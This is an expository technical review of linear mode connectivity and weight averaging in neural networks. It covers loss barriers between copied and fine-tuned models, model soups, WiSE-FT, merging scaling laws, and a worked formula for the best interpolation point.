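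Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which alone could explain the trend. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after they separated, however late that was, and restarted the learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each update). The barriers were the same as before, so the trend depends on the state of the network when it is copied, not on how many steps remain. After 2,000 steps, ResNet-20 still has 97% of its training left, but the order of the data no longer affects which low-loss region it ends up in.

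Singh and colleagues studied when the barrier appears by copying a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and measuring the error between the copies throughout the rest of training. (The 2,000 steps in the table are about five epochs.) Copies that separated after an epoch or two initially moved downhill together. Within 10 to 20 epochs, long before training ended, a ridge of higher error had formed between them, and it remained until the end. It was lower than the ridge between copies that separated at the start. Copies that separated at epoch 15 had only a small bump between them.

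### Siblings fine-tuned from one pretrained network

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint already share a long training run, so one would expect no barrier between them. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (*What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, 2020) tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays, using 50,000 images of each kind. There was generally no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same images, and some points between them were slightly better than either model. Two models trained from scratch on those images had a clear barrier between them, which was only slightly smaller when both started from the same random weights.

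For clip art, the fine-tuned siblings were also much closer together, with a distance of 178 between their weights, compared with 822 for the two models trained from scratch. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because for the chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and the pair trained from scratch still had a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues even found a small barrier between the best and last checkpoints of a single model trained from scratch on the X-rays. That model had begun to overfit (to fit its training images at the expense of new ones). The equivalent checkpoints of a fine-tuned model had no barrier.

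Siblings can stay connected even when they train on different data. The photographs, clip art and drawings cover the same 345 kinds of object, so a model fine-tuned on one style can also classify the others. When Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between models fine-tuned on different styles, accuracy rose in the middle of the line. They also extended the line between two siblings fine-tuned on the same style to α = −1 and α = 2, and found that both models lay close to the edge of the low-loss region.

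### Siblings that learned different shortcuts

Text classifiers were less reliable. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the new output layer. Some pairs had large barriers between them.

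The models fell into two groups, one of 88 and one of 12, and each model was connected to the others in its group but to none in the other group. On ordinary test sentences the groups were almost equally accurate, at 84.4% and 83.9%. They differed on a test of sentence pairs that use the same words but mean different things, such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly answer that one sentence follows from the other. The larger group got 30.1% of these pairs right and the smaller group 9.6%. Both scores are poor, but the smaller group was treating sentences as little more than unordered sets of words.

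Juneja and colleagues found two groups again in models that detect duplicate questions. In a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a single model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial barriers. More training didn't reliably bring the groups together. Some models near the boundary of the smaller group moved to the larger one, but those well inside either group moved further in. Reordering neurons didn't help either, because Ainsworth and colleagues' matching method left the neurons in their existing order when Juneja and colleagues ran it on pairs of these models.

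Juneja and colleagues found that the barriers became much smaller, and the two groups were no longer clearly visible, when they trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. A new output layer starts with random weights, so without this step the first updates to the rest of the network depend partly on chance. Training the output layer alone is a convex problem, so every run reaches nearly the same output layer before the rest of the network starts to change. This fits the results for copied networks. Juneja and colleagues also tried RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer pretraining. The fine-tuned models no longer formed clear groups, but the barriers between them were about as large as before, so longer shared training doesn't guarantee low barriers.

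### A parent and child that cannot be averaged

The clearest failure of averaging is between Qwen2.5, Alibaba's general language model, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model that Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly code-related data. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested four points on the line between the two models, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They measured coding with one test, MBPP, and general knowledge and reasoning with the average score on four others.

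| 7-billion-weight version | Qwen2.5 (α = 0) | α = 0.4 | Qwen2.5-Coder (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (MBPP) | 63.4% | 18.2% | 68.8% |
| General tests | 68.8% | 43.8% | 65.1% |

Random guessing would score about 31% on the general tests, so the model at α = 0.4 has lost most of what both of its sources had learned. In the versions with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the models between the two sources also scored below both of them on both kinds of test. The source models share all of Qwen2.5's pretraining, which is far more than any of the image classifiers shared.

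Baumann and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, on worked mathematics problems. They saved 15 checkpoints over 20,000 steps and interpolated between each one and the starting model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed smoothly along every line, with no pronounced dip. The run was long for fine-tuning, but the coding model's extra pretraining used more than 8,000 times as many tokens. They also tested only the skill being trained, so the results don't show whether the interpolated models kept their other abilities.

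### A smooth path from short answers to long reasoning

Further training can greatly change a language model's behaviour without creating a barrier. Some developers release a model in two versions, an instruct model that answers directly and a thinking model that writes out a long chain of reasoning first. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) interpolates between two such versions of Qwen3-4B, and between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. The table gives accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, where α = 0 is the model that answers directly.

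| | α = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | 78.4% | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, answers with a thinking section | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B pair, average accuracy | 34.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| 7B pair, accuracy on AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

Average accuracy rises along most of both interpolation lines. Except at α = 0.3 for Qwen3-4B, it is higher than a linear interpolation between the accuracies at the two ends. Behaviour changes less evenly than accuracy. The mixed Qwen3-4B never opens a thinking section at α = 0.3 and always opens one at α = 0.7.

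The bottom row dips at the midpoint. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the midpoint model scores 20%, while a straight line between the ends would give about 32%. The midpoint model never opened a thinking section on these problems, which probably explains much of the shortfall. The gap is only three or four problems, so it's weak evidence of a real barrier, but it shows that an average over several tests can hide a drop on one of them.

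Yang and colleagues argue that the two versions of Qwen3-4B are linearly mode connected because their weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, meaning that the two lists of weights point in almost the same direction. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because two networks with very similar weights can still have a barrier between them if the loss rises steeply in the direction of the small difference.

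### Connected on one task and not on another

A barrier depends on the data used to measure the loss. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving reward models for image generators, which score how well a picture fits a request and how much people would like it. Developers usually take a model that already understands images and fine-tune it on pairs of pictures that people have compared. This tends to damage its visual understanding. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, scores 76.5% on tests of visual understanding, such as counting objects or telling which one is on the left, while the model it was fine-tuned from scores 89.4%.

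Su and colleagues tried to recover the lost ability by interpolating between a small reward model of their own and its parent. On human preferences, the task of the fine-tuning, the mixed models scored above a straight line between the two models' scores, although none beat the fully fine-tuned model. On visual understanding they scored below the line, and the models closest to the parent did especially badly, so a little of the fine-tuning removed a disproportionate share of the parent's ability.

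Su and colleagues point out that linear mode connectivity concerns only the loss on the fine-tuning task, not other abilities. In the BERT models, by contrast, Juneja and colleagues found a hump in the loss between the two groups on ordinary sentences but not on the sentences designed to expose shortcuts. A test on one kind of data can therefore miss a barrier on another. The collapse between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder was more serious than either, because it affected both coding and general knowledge.

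### Which differences break the connection

A simple model of the barrier helps to separate the possible causes. Suppose two networks θ0 and θ1 are each at the bottom of a dip in the loss, and write d = θ1 − θ0. Singh and colleagues derive this approximation for the height of the barrier at path coefficient α:

B(α) ≈ ½·α(1 − α)·dᵀHd

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, averaged over the two networks. The term dᵀHd is the squared distance between the networks, with each direction weighted by its curvature. A short move in a sharply curved direction can therefore raise the loss much more than a long move in a flat one. The barrier is highest at the midpoint if the curvature is similar at both networks.

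**Distance.** Singh and colleagues tested the formula on ResNet-20 copies that separated at different epochs. It predicted barrier heights roughly correctly, but needed both distance and curvature to do so. The formula is less accurate when the networks are far apart. In their toy example, the loss (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, with a hump of height 1 between them. The formula predicts a hump of 4, because the minima are 2 apart and the curvature at each is 8. Juneja and colleagues found that distance separated their two groups of BERT models about as well as barriers did, but it did not determine barrier height, since pairs within a group had different barriers from pairs across groups at the same distance.

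**Learning rate.** Larger updates could carry two copies into different regions before either has settled, but the evidence for this is indirect. Frankle and colleagues removed 98.5% of the weights of VGG-16, reset the rest to their starting values and trained two copies from there. The copies had a barrier between them with the standard learning rate, but none when the learning rate rose gradually over the first 30,000 steps. However, the two recipes also left different sets of weights in the network, so the learning rate wasn't the only difference. Singh and colleagues found that a lower learning rate left ResNet-20 copies at smaller angles to each other. Under the formula, this would correspond to lower barriers if the distances shrank too.

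The full-length runs on CIFAR-10 and the 20,000 steps of mathematics fine-tuning both suggest that many steps of separate training don't create a barrier on their own. Both were far shorter than the training of Qwen2.5-Coder, which used trillions of tokens.

**Data.** Fine-tuning on different data is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues' models stayed connected after fine-tuning on photographs and on drawings, while Juneja and colleagues' models became disconnected after fine-tuning on the same sentences. These datasets were all fairly small, though, and a large amount of very different data may have a different effect.

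The Qwen2.5-Coder result doesn't show which of these factors was responsible. Baumann and colleagues compared models that Alibaba had already released, so the model, the amount of training, the data and probably the learning rate all differ from those in their own fine-tuning run. A cleaner test would be to continue pretraining one model on code, save checkpoints along the way and interpolate between each one and the starting model, then repeat the process with general text. That would show when the barrier appears and whether it depends on the data or only on the amount of training.

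## How much does averaging separately fine-tuned models gain?

When there is no barrier between two networks, their average works, but it is worth using only if it beats the better of the two. When the source models are already strong, averaging usually gains less than one percentage point over the best of them on ordinary test data, and a few points on data that differ from the training set. In some cases it lowers accuracy by several points or ruins the model.

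### Averaging along one training run

The method began with checkpoints of a single run. Izmailov and colleagues called their 2018 version stochastic weight averaging (SWA), and it works like this:

1. Train the network in the usual way for about 75% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Keep training, but hold the learning rate at a fairly high constant value instead of lowering it toward zero. The weights then keep moving, so later checkpoints differ from one another. (Repeatedly lowering the rate and resetting it also works.)
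3. At the end of each epoch, add the current weights to a running average. Training continues from the current weights, not from the average.
4. After the last epoch, run the averaged network over the training data once to record the statistics that batch normalisation needs.

On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of three image classifiers by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points over conventional training with the same number of epochs. With 50% more epochs, the gains grew to between 1.3 and 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10, SWA raised the accuracy of the same three classifiers by about 0.3 points. These comparisons are fairly strict, because Izmailov and colleagues set the usual number of epochs at the point where conventional training stopped improving. Their ImageNet comparison is looser. Ten more epochs of training with SWA raised the accuracy of a finished ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.97%, but they did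 not report the effect of ten more epochs of conventional training.

The individual checkpoints don't need to be accurate for their average to be. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate and averaged the checkpoints from epoch 140 onward. Each checkpoint had an accuracy of about 65%. The network with the averaged weights had an accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 80.8% for the same network trained conventionally.

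SWA is also nearly as accurate as an ensemble that averages the networks' outputs. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the averaged network reached 79.8%, the same as an ensemble of 6 to 12 networks collected along one run. For the wide ResNet, it reached 81.5%, compared with 82.3% for the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues explain the similarity with a Taylor expansion. If the checkpoints lie within a small distance Δ of their average, the differences between their predictions are proportional to Δ, but the difference between the averaged network's predictions and the ensemble's is proportional to only Δ². In their test, the averaged network and the ensemble gave the same label to 95% of the images, while consecutive checkpoints agreed on at most 87%.

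Some practitioners already averaged along a run before SWA, using an exponential moving average, which updates at every step and gives recent weights the most influence. A later method averages only the latest few checkpoints. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that all these methods remove noise from the weights and so may do the same job as lowering the learning rate. That would explain why SWA improves so much on its own noisy checkpoints but much less on a conventional run, which has already lowered its learning rate.

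### Model soups

In 2022, *Model soups* extended averaging from one run to many. Developers who fine-tune a large model usually try dozens of settings, such as different learning rates, numbers of epochs and ways of distorting the training images. They then keep the model that does best on held-out data and throw the others away. A soup puts the others to use. The simplest recipe, the uniform soup, averages all of them with equal weight. The greedy soup chooses among them:

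1. Measure every fine-tuned model on held-out data and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start with the best model.
3. Average the next model on the list with those already in the soup, all with equal weight, and measure the result on the held-out data.
4. If accuracy has not fallen, keep the new model in the soup. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the end of the list.

The greedy soup can't be worse than the best single model on the held-out data, because it starts from that model and never accepts a drop, but it could still be worse on new data. It takes no extra training if the developer was going to run the whole search anyway, but someone who planned to fine-tune only once would have to do all the other runs too.

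In its main experiments, *Model soups* fine-tuned four models on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN and BASIC had learned to match images with captions from the web, and Google's ViT-G had learned from about three billion labelled images. The team held out about 2% of ImageNet's training images. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which contain the same kinds of object under different conditions: a new collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and other artistic versions, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that had fooled an earlier classifier.

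| | Best single model | Uniform soup | Greedy soup | Greedy output ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 72 models, ImageNet | 80.38% | 79.97% | 81.03% | 81.90% |
| CLIP, shifted sets | 47.83% | 51.45% | 50.75% | 49.44% |
| ViT-G, 58 models, ImageNet | 90.72% | not reported | 90.94% | 90.93% |
| ViT-G, shifted sets | 84.38% | not reported | 85.02% | 84.33% |
| BASIC, 20 models, ImageNet | 90.83% | not reported | 90.98% | 91.02% |
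| BASIC, shifted sets | 85.63% | not reported | 86.40% | 86.20% |

The ensemble column shows results for the same greedy recipe, except that it averages the chosen models' outputs instead of their weights. For ALIGN, the greedy soup beat the best of 12 models by 0.5 points.

The ViT-G soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, the highest accuracy reported up to then and just above the 90.88% of a model that needed more computation. It beat the best single model by 0.22 points, or about 110 of the 50,000 test images. This gain was statistically significant, and it came on top of earlier averaging, since each single model was already a moving average along its own run. A greedy ensemble did no better on ImageNet and did worse on the shifted test sets. For CLIP, though, the greedy ensemble gained 1.5 points on ImageNet, more than twice as much as the greedy soup.

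A greedy soup usually leaves out most of the models. It kept 5 of the 72 CLIP models, 5 of the 12 ALIGN models and 14 of the 58 ViT-G models. Trying the CLIP models in random order instead of from best to worst lowered the soup's accuracy from 81.03% to 80.79%. The team also learned each model's share of the average by gradient descent on the held-out images. With separate shares for every layer, this reached 81.37%, but it requires holding all the models in memory at once.

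### When soups fail

The uniform CLIP soup was less accurate on ImageNet than the best single model because the search had included some bad settings. Models fine-tuned with a high learning rate can be separated from the rest by a barrier, and a uniform soup includes them anyway. The greedy recipe leaves them out because they lower held-out accuracy. *Model soups* reports that uniform soups beat the best single model only when every model in the search was accurate, as with ALIGN.

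Averaging was much more fragile for text classifiers. The team fine-tuned five language models, all versions of BERT or T5 (an older Google language model), on four tasks, training 32 models for each combination. The learning rates covered a very wide range, from one millionth to one thousandth. The uniform soup scored below the best single model in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other. For the largest T5 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best single model scored 82.7% and the uniform soup 50.2%, about the same as guessing. The greedy soup scored 84.8%. Across all 20 combinations, it beat the best single model in 10 and tied in 10. The improvements were mostly small, and the 2.1-point gain on RTE amounts to about six of the 277 examples in the evaluation set.

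Soups also lack one advantage of ensembles. An ensemble is usually better calibrated than its members, meaning its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. *Model soups* averaged 20 CLIP models that differed only in random seed, and accuracy improved but calibration did not.

### Averaging a model with its own starting checkpoint

Fine-tuning tends to make a model better at its target task and worse at related ones. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a fine-tuned CLIP model with those of the original to try to keep the strengths of both. The method requires a starting checkpoint that can already do the task. CLIP can, because it classifies a photograph by checking which label's caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits it best.

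The table gives accuracy for a large CLIP model, where α = 0 is the original and α = 1 is the version fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Test set | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Fresh photographs (ImageNetV2) | 70.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Artistic versions (ImageNet-R) | 89.0% | 89.4% | 79.8% |
| Sketches | 60.9% | 64.7% | 57.9% |
| Objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) | 69.1% | 71.1% | 63.3% |
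| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 77.7% | 79.9% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 76.9% | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by almost ten points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets by almost five. The midpoint beat both models on all six test sets. It beat the fine-tuned model by 0.6 points on ImageNet. On the shifted sets, it beat the fine-tuned model by an average of 8.3 points and the original by 3.5. Choosing the best α for each column of results added at most half a point to these averages, but that choice used the test scores.

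The target-task gains were larger on smaller datasets. At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets that Wortsman and colleagues tried, including by 0.6 points on ImageNet, 1.7 on car models, 2.5 on types of scene and 2.8 on textures. On six more kinds of distribution shift, including satellite images from other places and frames from videos, the same average beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on the original data.

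WiSE-FT also made results less sensitive to the fine-tuning settings. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart could differ by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets, so ImageNet accuracy alone isn't enough to choose the better one. Wortsman and colleagues found that by changing only α, they could match or beat the results of other fine-tuning settings without training new models. Averaging a CLIP soup with the starting checkpoint in the same way further raised the soup's accuracy on the shifted sets.

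Averaging lowered target accuracy when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer. The midpoint scored 83.7% on ImageNet, against 85.2% for the fine-tuned model, but it was 3.3 points better on the shifted sets. For a model trained on labelled photographs instead of captions, they used α = 0.8, which gained 2.2 points on the shifted sets and stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

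### How many models are worth merging?

According to Song and Zheng, merging has since become a mainstream part of language model development, helped by free tools such as MergeKit, and merged models have topped public rankings such as the Open LLM Leaderboard. These rankings compare models from different developers rather than a merged model with the models it was made from, so they don't measure how much averaging contributed.

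Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured that contribution more systematically. They took Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and fine-tuned each size separately on nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then merged groups of one to nine of these specialists, 10,866 merged models in total, and measured each model's loss on new text. For every group size k they averaged the loss over many different groups. The averages closely follow the formula

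loss(k) = floor + A/(k + b)

where the floor is the loss that merging would approach with a very large number of models, A is the size of the possible improvement and b is a small correction. Larger models have a lower floor and generally a smaller A. Four merging methods, from plain averaging to methods that drop part of each task vector, all gave curves of this shape, and the differences between them shrank as models and groups grew.

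The 1/k shape follows from a simple argument. Merging k specialists by plain averaging adds the mean of their k task vectors to the starting weights. Treat the task vectors as random draws around a common mean μ, with covariance Σ. The mean of k draws has the same expected value, μ, but its covariance is only Σ/k. Close to the starting weights, the loss is roughly a quadratic function with curvature H, so the leftover randomness adds

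½·Tr(HΣ)/k

to the expected loss. (Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so this term adds up the spread in each direction weighted by how sharply the loss curves there.) The floor is the loss at the starting weights plus μ.

If b is zero, merging five models removes 80% of the gap between the average specialist and the floor, and merging nine removes 89%. Wang and colleagues find that the curve starts to flatten at five or six models.

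These results show how quickly merging reaches its limit, but not whether a merged model beats the best of its sources. The curve starts at k = 1 with the average performance of the specialists, including on subjects they did not train on. A merged model could improve greatly on that average and still be worse at algebra than the algebra specialist. The theory allows this because it does not require the floor to be lower than the loss of the best single model. In addition, the formula describes randomly chosen groups, whereas a greedy soup selects its members.

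### Restoring a reasoning model's habits

Developers often have many example answers for a new task but no written reasoning to go with them. If they fine-tune a language model that reasons before it answers on these answers alone, it may stop reasoning. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, use a method similar to WiSE-FT: they fine-tune on the answers, then average the result with the original model. To choose α, they try several values on a few hundred held-out prompts and keep the largest at which the merged model still reasons on every prompt.

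They tested four open models of 7 or 15 billion weights on two tasks, programming in Rust and summarising text. The general score averages three unrelated tests of mathematics, science and following instructions.

| | Target: original | Target: fine-tuned | Target: merged | General: original | General: fine-tuned | General: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, OpenThinker | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
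| Rust, Qwen R1-D | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| Rust, Olmo3 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Rust, Apriel | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| Summaries, OpenThinker | 83.8 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 46.9 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen R1-D | 78.3 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 49.9 |
| Summaries, Olmo3 | 88.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 61.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Summaries, Apriel | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 58.4 | 43.4 | 57.7 |

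The merged model beat the original on the target task in all eight cases, and merging restored most of the general ability lost in fine-tuning. OpenThinker's general score fell from 46.9 to 20.0 after fine-tuning on summarisation, and merging raised it to 45.0. The procedure cost between $1 and $10 per model. On Rust, each of the four merged models also beat the same model trained by RLVR, which cost at least several times as much.

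The merged model did less well against the better of its two sources, scoring higher in three cases and lower in three. In the other two, both with Olmo3, the fine-tuned model still reasoned on every prompt, so the rule chose α = 1 and there was no averaging. In all three cases where the merged model scored higher, the original and fine-tuned models were within two points of each other on the target task. The biggest loss was for Qwen R1-D on Rust, where fine-tuning had raised the score by almost 20 points and merging lowered it by 8.5. The rule chooses α based only on whether the model reasons, so it cannot detect such losses.

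### When the starting model can't do the task

Averaging with the starting checkpoint is least useful when that checkpoint has almost none of the target skill. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-2B, a small Alibaba model for images and text, to find paths through a grid. Training raised its accuracy on these problems from 3.5% to 78.7% but damaged some other skills. For example, its accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5% to 71.3%.

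Kumar and colleagues tried to undo the damage with WiSE-FT at nine values of α. The last column is for their own method, which penalises the model during training when its predictions on random strings of tokens move away from the original model's.

| | α = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | α = 1 | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3.5% | 20.0% | 55.3% | 71.5% | 64.7% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
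| Counting | 82.5% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 74.1% | 71.1% | 71.3% | 79.6% |
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVista) | 56.0% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 65.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 63.6% |

No averaged model navigated as well as the trained one. The best of them, at α = 0.6, lost 7.2 points and recovered only about a quarter of the lost counting ability. At α = 0.5 the model recovered about two thirds of that ability, but its navigation score fell by more than 23 points. The penalty method did better on both navigation and counting, and its navigation score was 15.5 points above the best average's. On MathVista, however, the midpoint beat both of its source models by at least 3.6 points, so averaging can improve one skill while damaging another.

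The navigation scores don't change smoothly either. Moving a tenth of the way back toward the original model, from α = 1 to α = 0.9, lowered the score by 14 points, although the models at 0.6 and 0.7 scored higher than the one at 0.9. This sweep covers one task and one trained model, and Kumar and colleagues had an interest in showing their alternative was better. But the drop is too large to dismiss as noise, and it fits the Qwen R1-D result, where the original model was also much worse than the fine-tuned one at the target task. CLIP was a more favourable case because it classified 76.6% of ImageNet correctly before fine-tuning.

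The table below compares averaged models with the best single model on the same test. For stochastic weight averaging, the single model comes from a conventional training run of the same length. Scores are percentages or points out of 100.

| Study | Source models | Test | Best single model | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | Checkpoints of one run, wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 81.46 | +0.64 |
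| *Model soups* | 72 CLIP siblings, uniform | ImageNet | 80.38 | 79.97 | −0.41 |
| *Model soups* | 72 CLIP siblings, greedy | ImageNet | 80.38 | 81.03 | +0.65 |
| *Model soups* | 58 ViT-G siblings, greedy | ImageNet | 90.72 | 90.94 | +0.22 |
| *Model soups* | 32 T5 siblings, uniform | RTE | 82.7 | 50.2 | −32.5 |
| Wortsman and colleagues | CLIP parent and child, α = 0.5 | ImageNet | 86.2 | 86.8 | +0.6 |
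| Wortsman and colleagues | CLIP parent and child, α = 0.5 | Five shifted sets | 73.4 | 76.9 | +3.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Apriel parent and child | Rust | 63.6 | 66.5 | +2.9 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen R1-D parent and child | Rust | 50.1 | 41.6 | −8.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3-VL parent and child, α = 0.6 | Navigation | 78.7 | 71.5 | −7.2 |

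## What decides whether the best model lies between two trained models or beyond them?

The best point on the line through two models can lie in the middle, close to one end or past it. For example, the midpoint between a CLIP model and its fine-tuned version beat both of them, while every average of a trained navigation model with its starting checkpoint navigated worse than the trained model. The position of the best point depends on the size and direction of the two models' errors, and if the loss is shaped like a simple bowl, one formula gives that position in every case.

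### A formula for the best point

Suppose the loss is a perfectly round bowl whose lowest point is at some ideal list of weights θ*. A model's error is the difference between its weights and the ideal ones, so the two models have errors e0 = θ0 − θ* and e1 = θ1 − θ*. Measure the loss from the bottom of the bowl and take it to be half the squared length of the error. The model at path coefficient α then has the error

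e(α) = (1 − α)·e0 + α·e1 = e0 − α·(e0 − e1)

Its loss, ½|e(α)|², is a parabola in α. The parabola is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

α* = ⟨e0, e0 − e1⟩ / |e0 − e1|²

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The best model is the point on the line closest to θ*.

Let model 1 be the better of the two. The best point lies past it when α* is greater than 1, meaning that ⟨e0, e0 − e1⟩ is greater than |e0 − e1|². Subtracting the right side from both leaves ⟨e1, e0 − e1⟩ > 0, or

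⟨e0, e1⟩ > |e1|²

Dividing both sides by |e0|·|e1| shows that the cosine of the angle between the errors must be greater than |e1|/|e0|. If model 1 is half as far from the ideal weights as model 0, extrapolation helps when the errors are less than 60 degrees apart. If the two models are equally far from the ideal weights, the ratio is 1, which no cosine can exceed. The best point is then the midpoint, whatever the angle.

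The condition ⟨e1, e0 − e1⟩ > 0 also means that the loss is still falling at model 1 along the line from model 0. In this form it applies to any smooth loss, not just a bowl-shaped one. If the loss is still falling at model 1, a short enough step past it lowers the loss further. If model 1 has fully converged on a loss, the slope there is zero, so a short extrapolation can't improve that loss.

Many training methods deliberately stop a model before it reaches the lowest task loss. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) analyses fine-tuning with a penalty of ½μ·τᵀSτ, where τ is the task vector, μ sets the penalty's strength and S penalizes some directions more than others. When training converges, the gradients of the task loss and the penalty cancel, so the task loss still has gradient −μSτ. Moving slightly further along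 τ therefore lowers the task loss at a rate of μ·τᵀSτ, which can't be negative. For a single weight, if the task loss and penalty are quadratic with equal curvature, the model stops halfway to the ideal weight, and the best multiple of τ, α*, is 2.

### Three worked pairs

Each model in the following pairs has only two weights. The first coordinate of its error is what the model still has to learn, and the second is a side effect of the particular training data and their order. The starting error is (1, 0) in the two parent-and-child pairs.

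| Pair | e0 | e1 | Loss of model 0 | Loss of model 1 | α* | Loss at α* | Loss at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| Parent and undertrained child | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.500 | 0.185 | 2.35 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| Parent and overtrained child | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.130 | 0.85 | 0.118 | 0.343 |

The siblings have unrelated errors of equal size, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their difference is (1, −1), so α* = 1/2 and the best model on the line is the midpoint. Its error is (0.5, 0.5), and its loss is half that of either sibling.

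The undertrained child has removed 40% of its parent's error and gained a small side effect. The difference between them is (0.4, −0.1), so the loss is lowest at α* = 0.4/0.17 = 2.35. The error at that point is about (0.06, 0.24), and the loss is 0.029, compared with 0.185 for the child. Since a parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, every α between 1 and 3.7 gives a lower loss than the child.

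The overtrained child has learned nearly everything in the first direction but has a large side effect in the second. It differs from the parent by (0.9, −0.5), so α* = 0.9/1.06 = 0.85. Moving back toward the parent to α* lowers the loss from 0.130 to 0.118, while extrapolating to α = 1.5 more than doubles it. The overtrained child is the better of the two, so you can't tell from a child's loss alone whether extrapolation will improve it.

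Nobody knows θ* for a real network, but three measurements of the loss are enough to fix a parabola. Let D be the amount by which the loss at the midpoint lies below the mean of the two models' losses. Then

α* = ½ + (L0 − L1) / (8·D)

so the best point lies past model 1 when its advantage over model 0 is more than four times the dip. For the undertrained child, the advantage is 0.315 and the midpoint loss is 0.321, which makes D = 0.021 and returns α* = 2.35. For the overtrained child, D is 0.133 and the advantage is only 0.37. A parent and child with almost no dip between them are therefore the best candidates for extrapolation, though a very small D also makes the estimate unreliable, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the measurements.

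### When the bowl is not round

The loss surface of a real network curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. If H is the matrix of curvatures, the loss near the ideal weights is ½·eᵀHe, and the formula for α* still holds with each dot product ⟨a, b⟩ replaced by aᵀHb, so directions with high curvature count for more. In the example of the undertrained child, giving the second direction 40 times the curvature of the first raises the child's loss to 0.38, still better than its parent's 0.50, but lowers α* from 2.35 to 0.71. The best point moves from well beyond the child to between the two models, even though neither model's weights have changed. The switch happens when the second direction has 24 times the curvature of the first.

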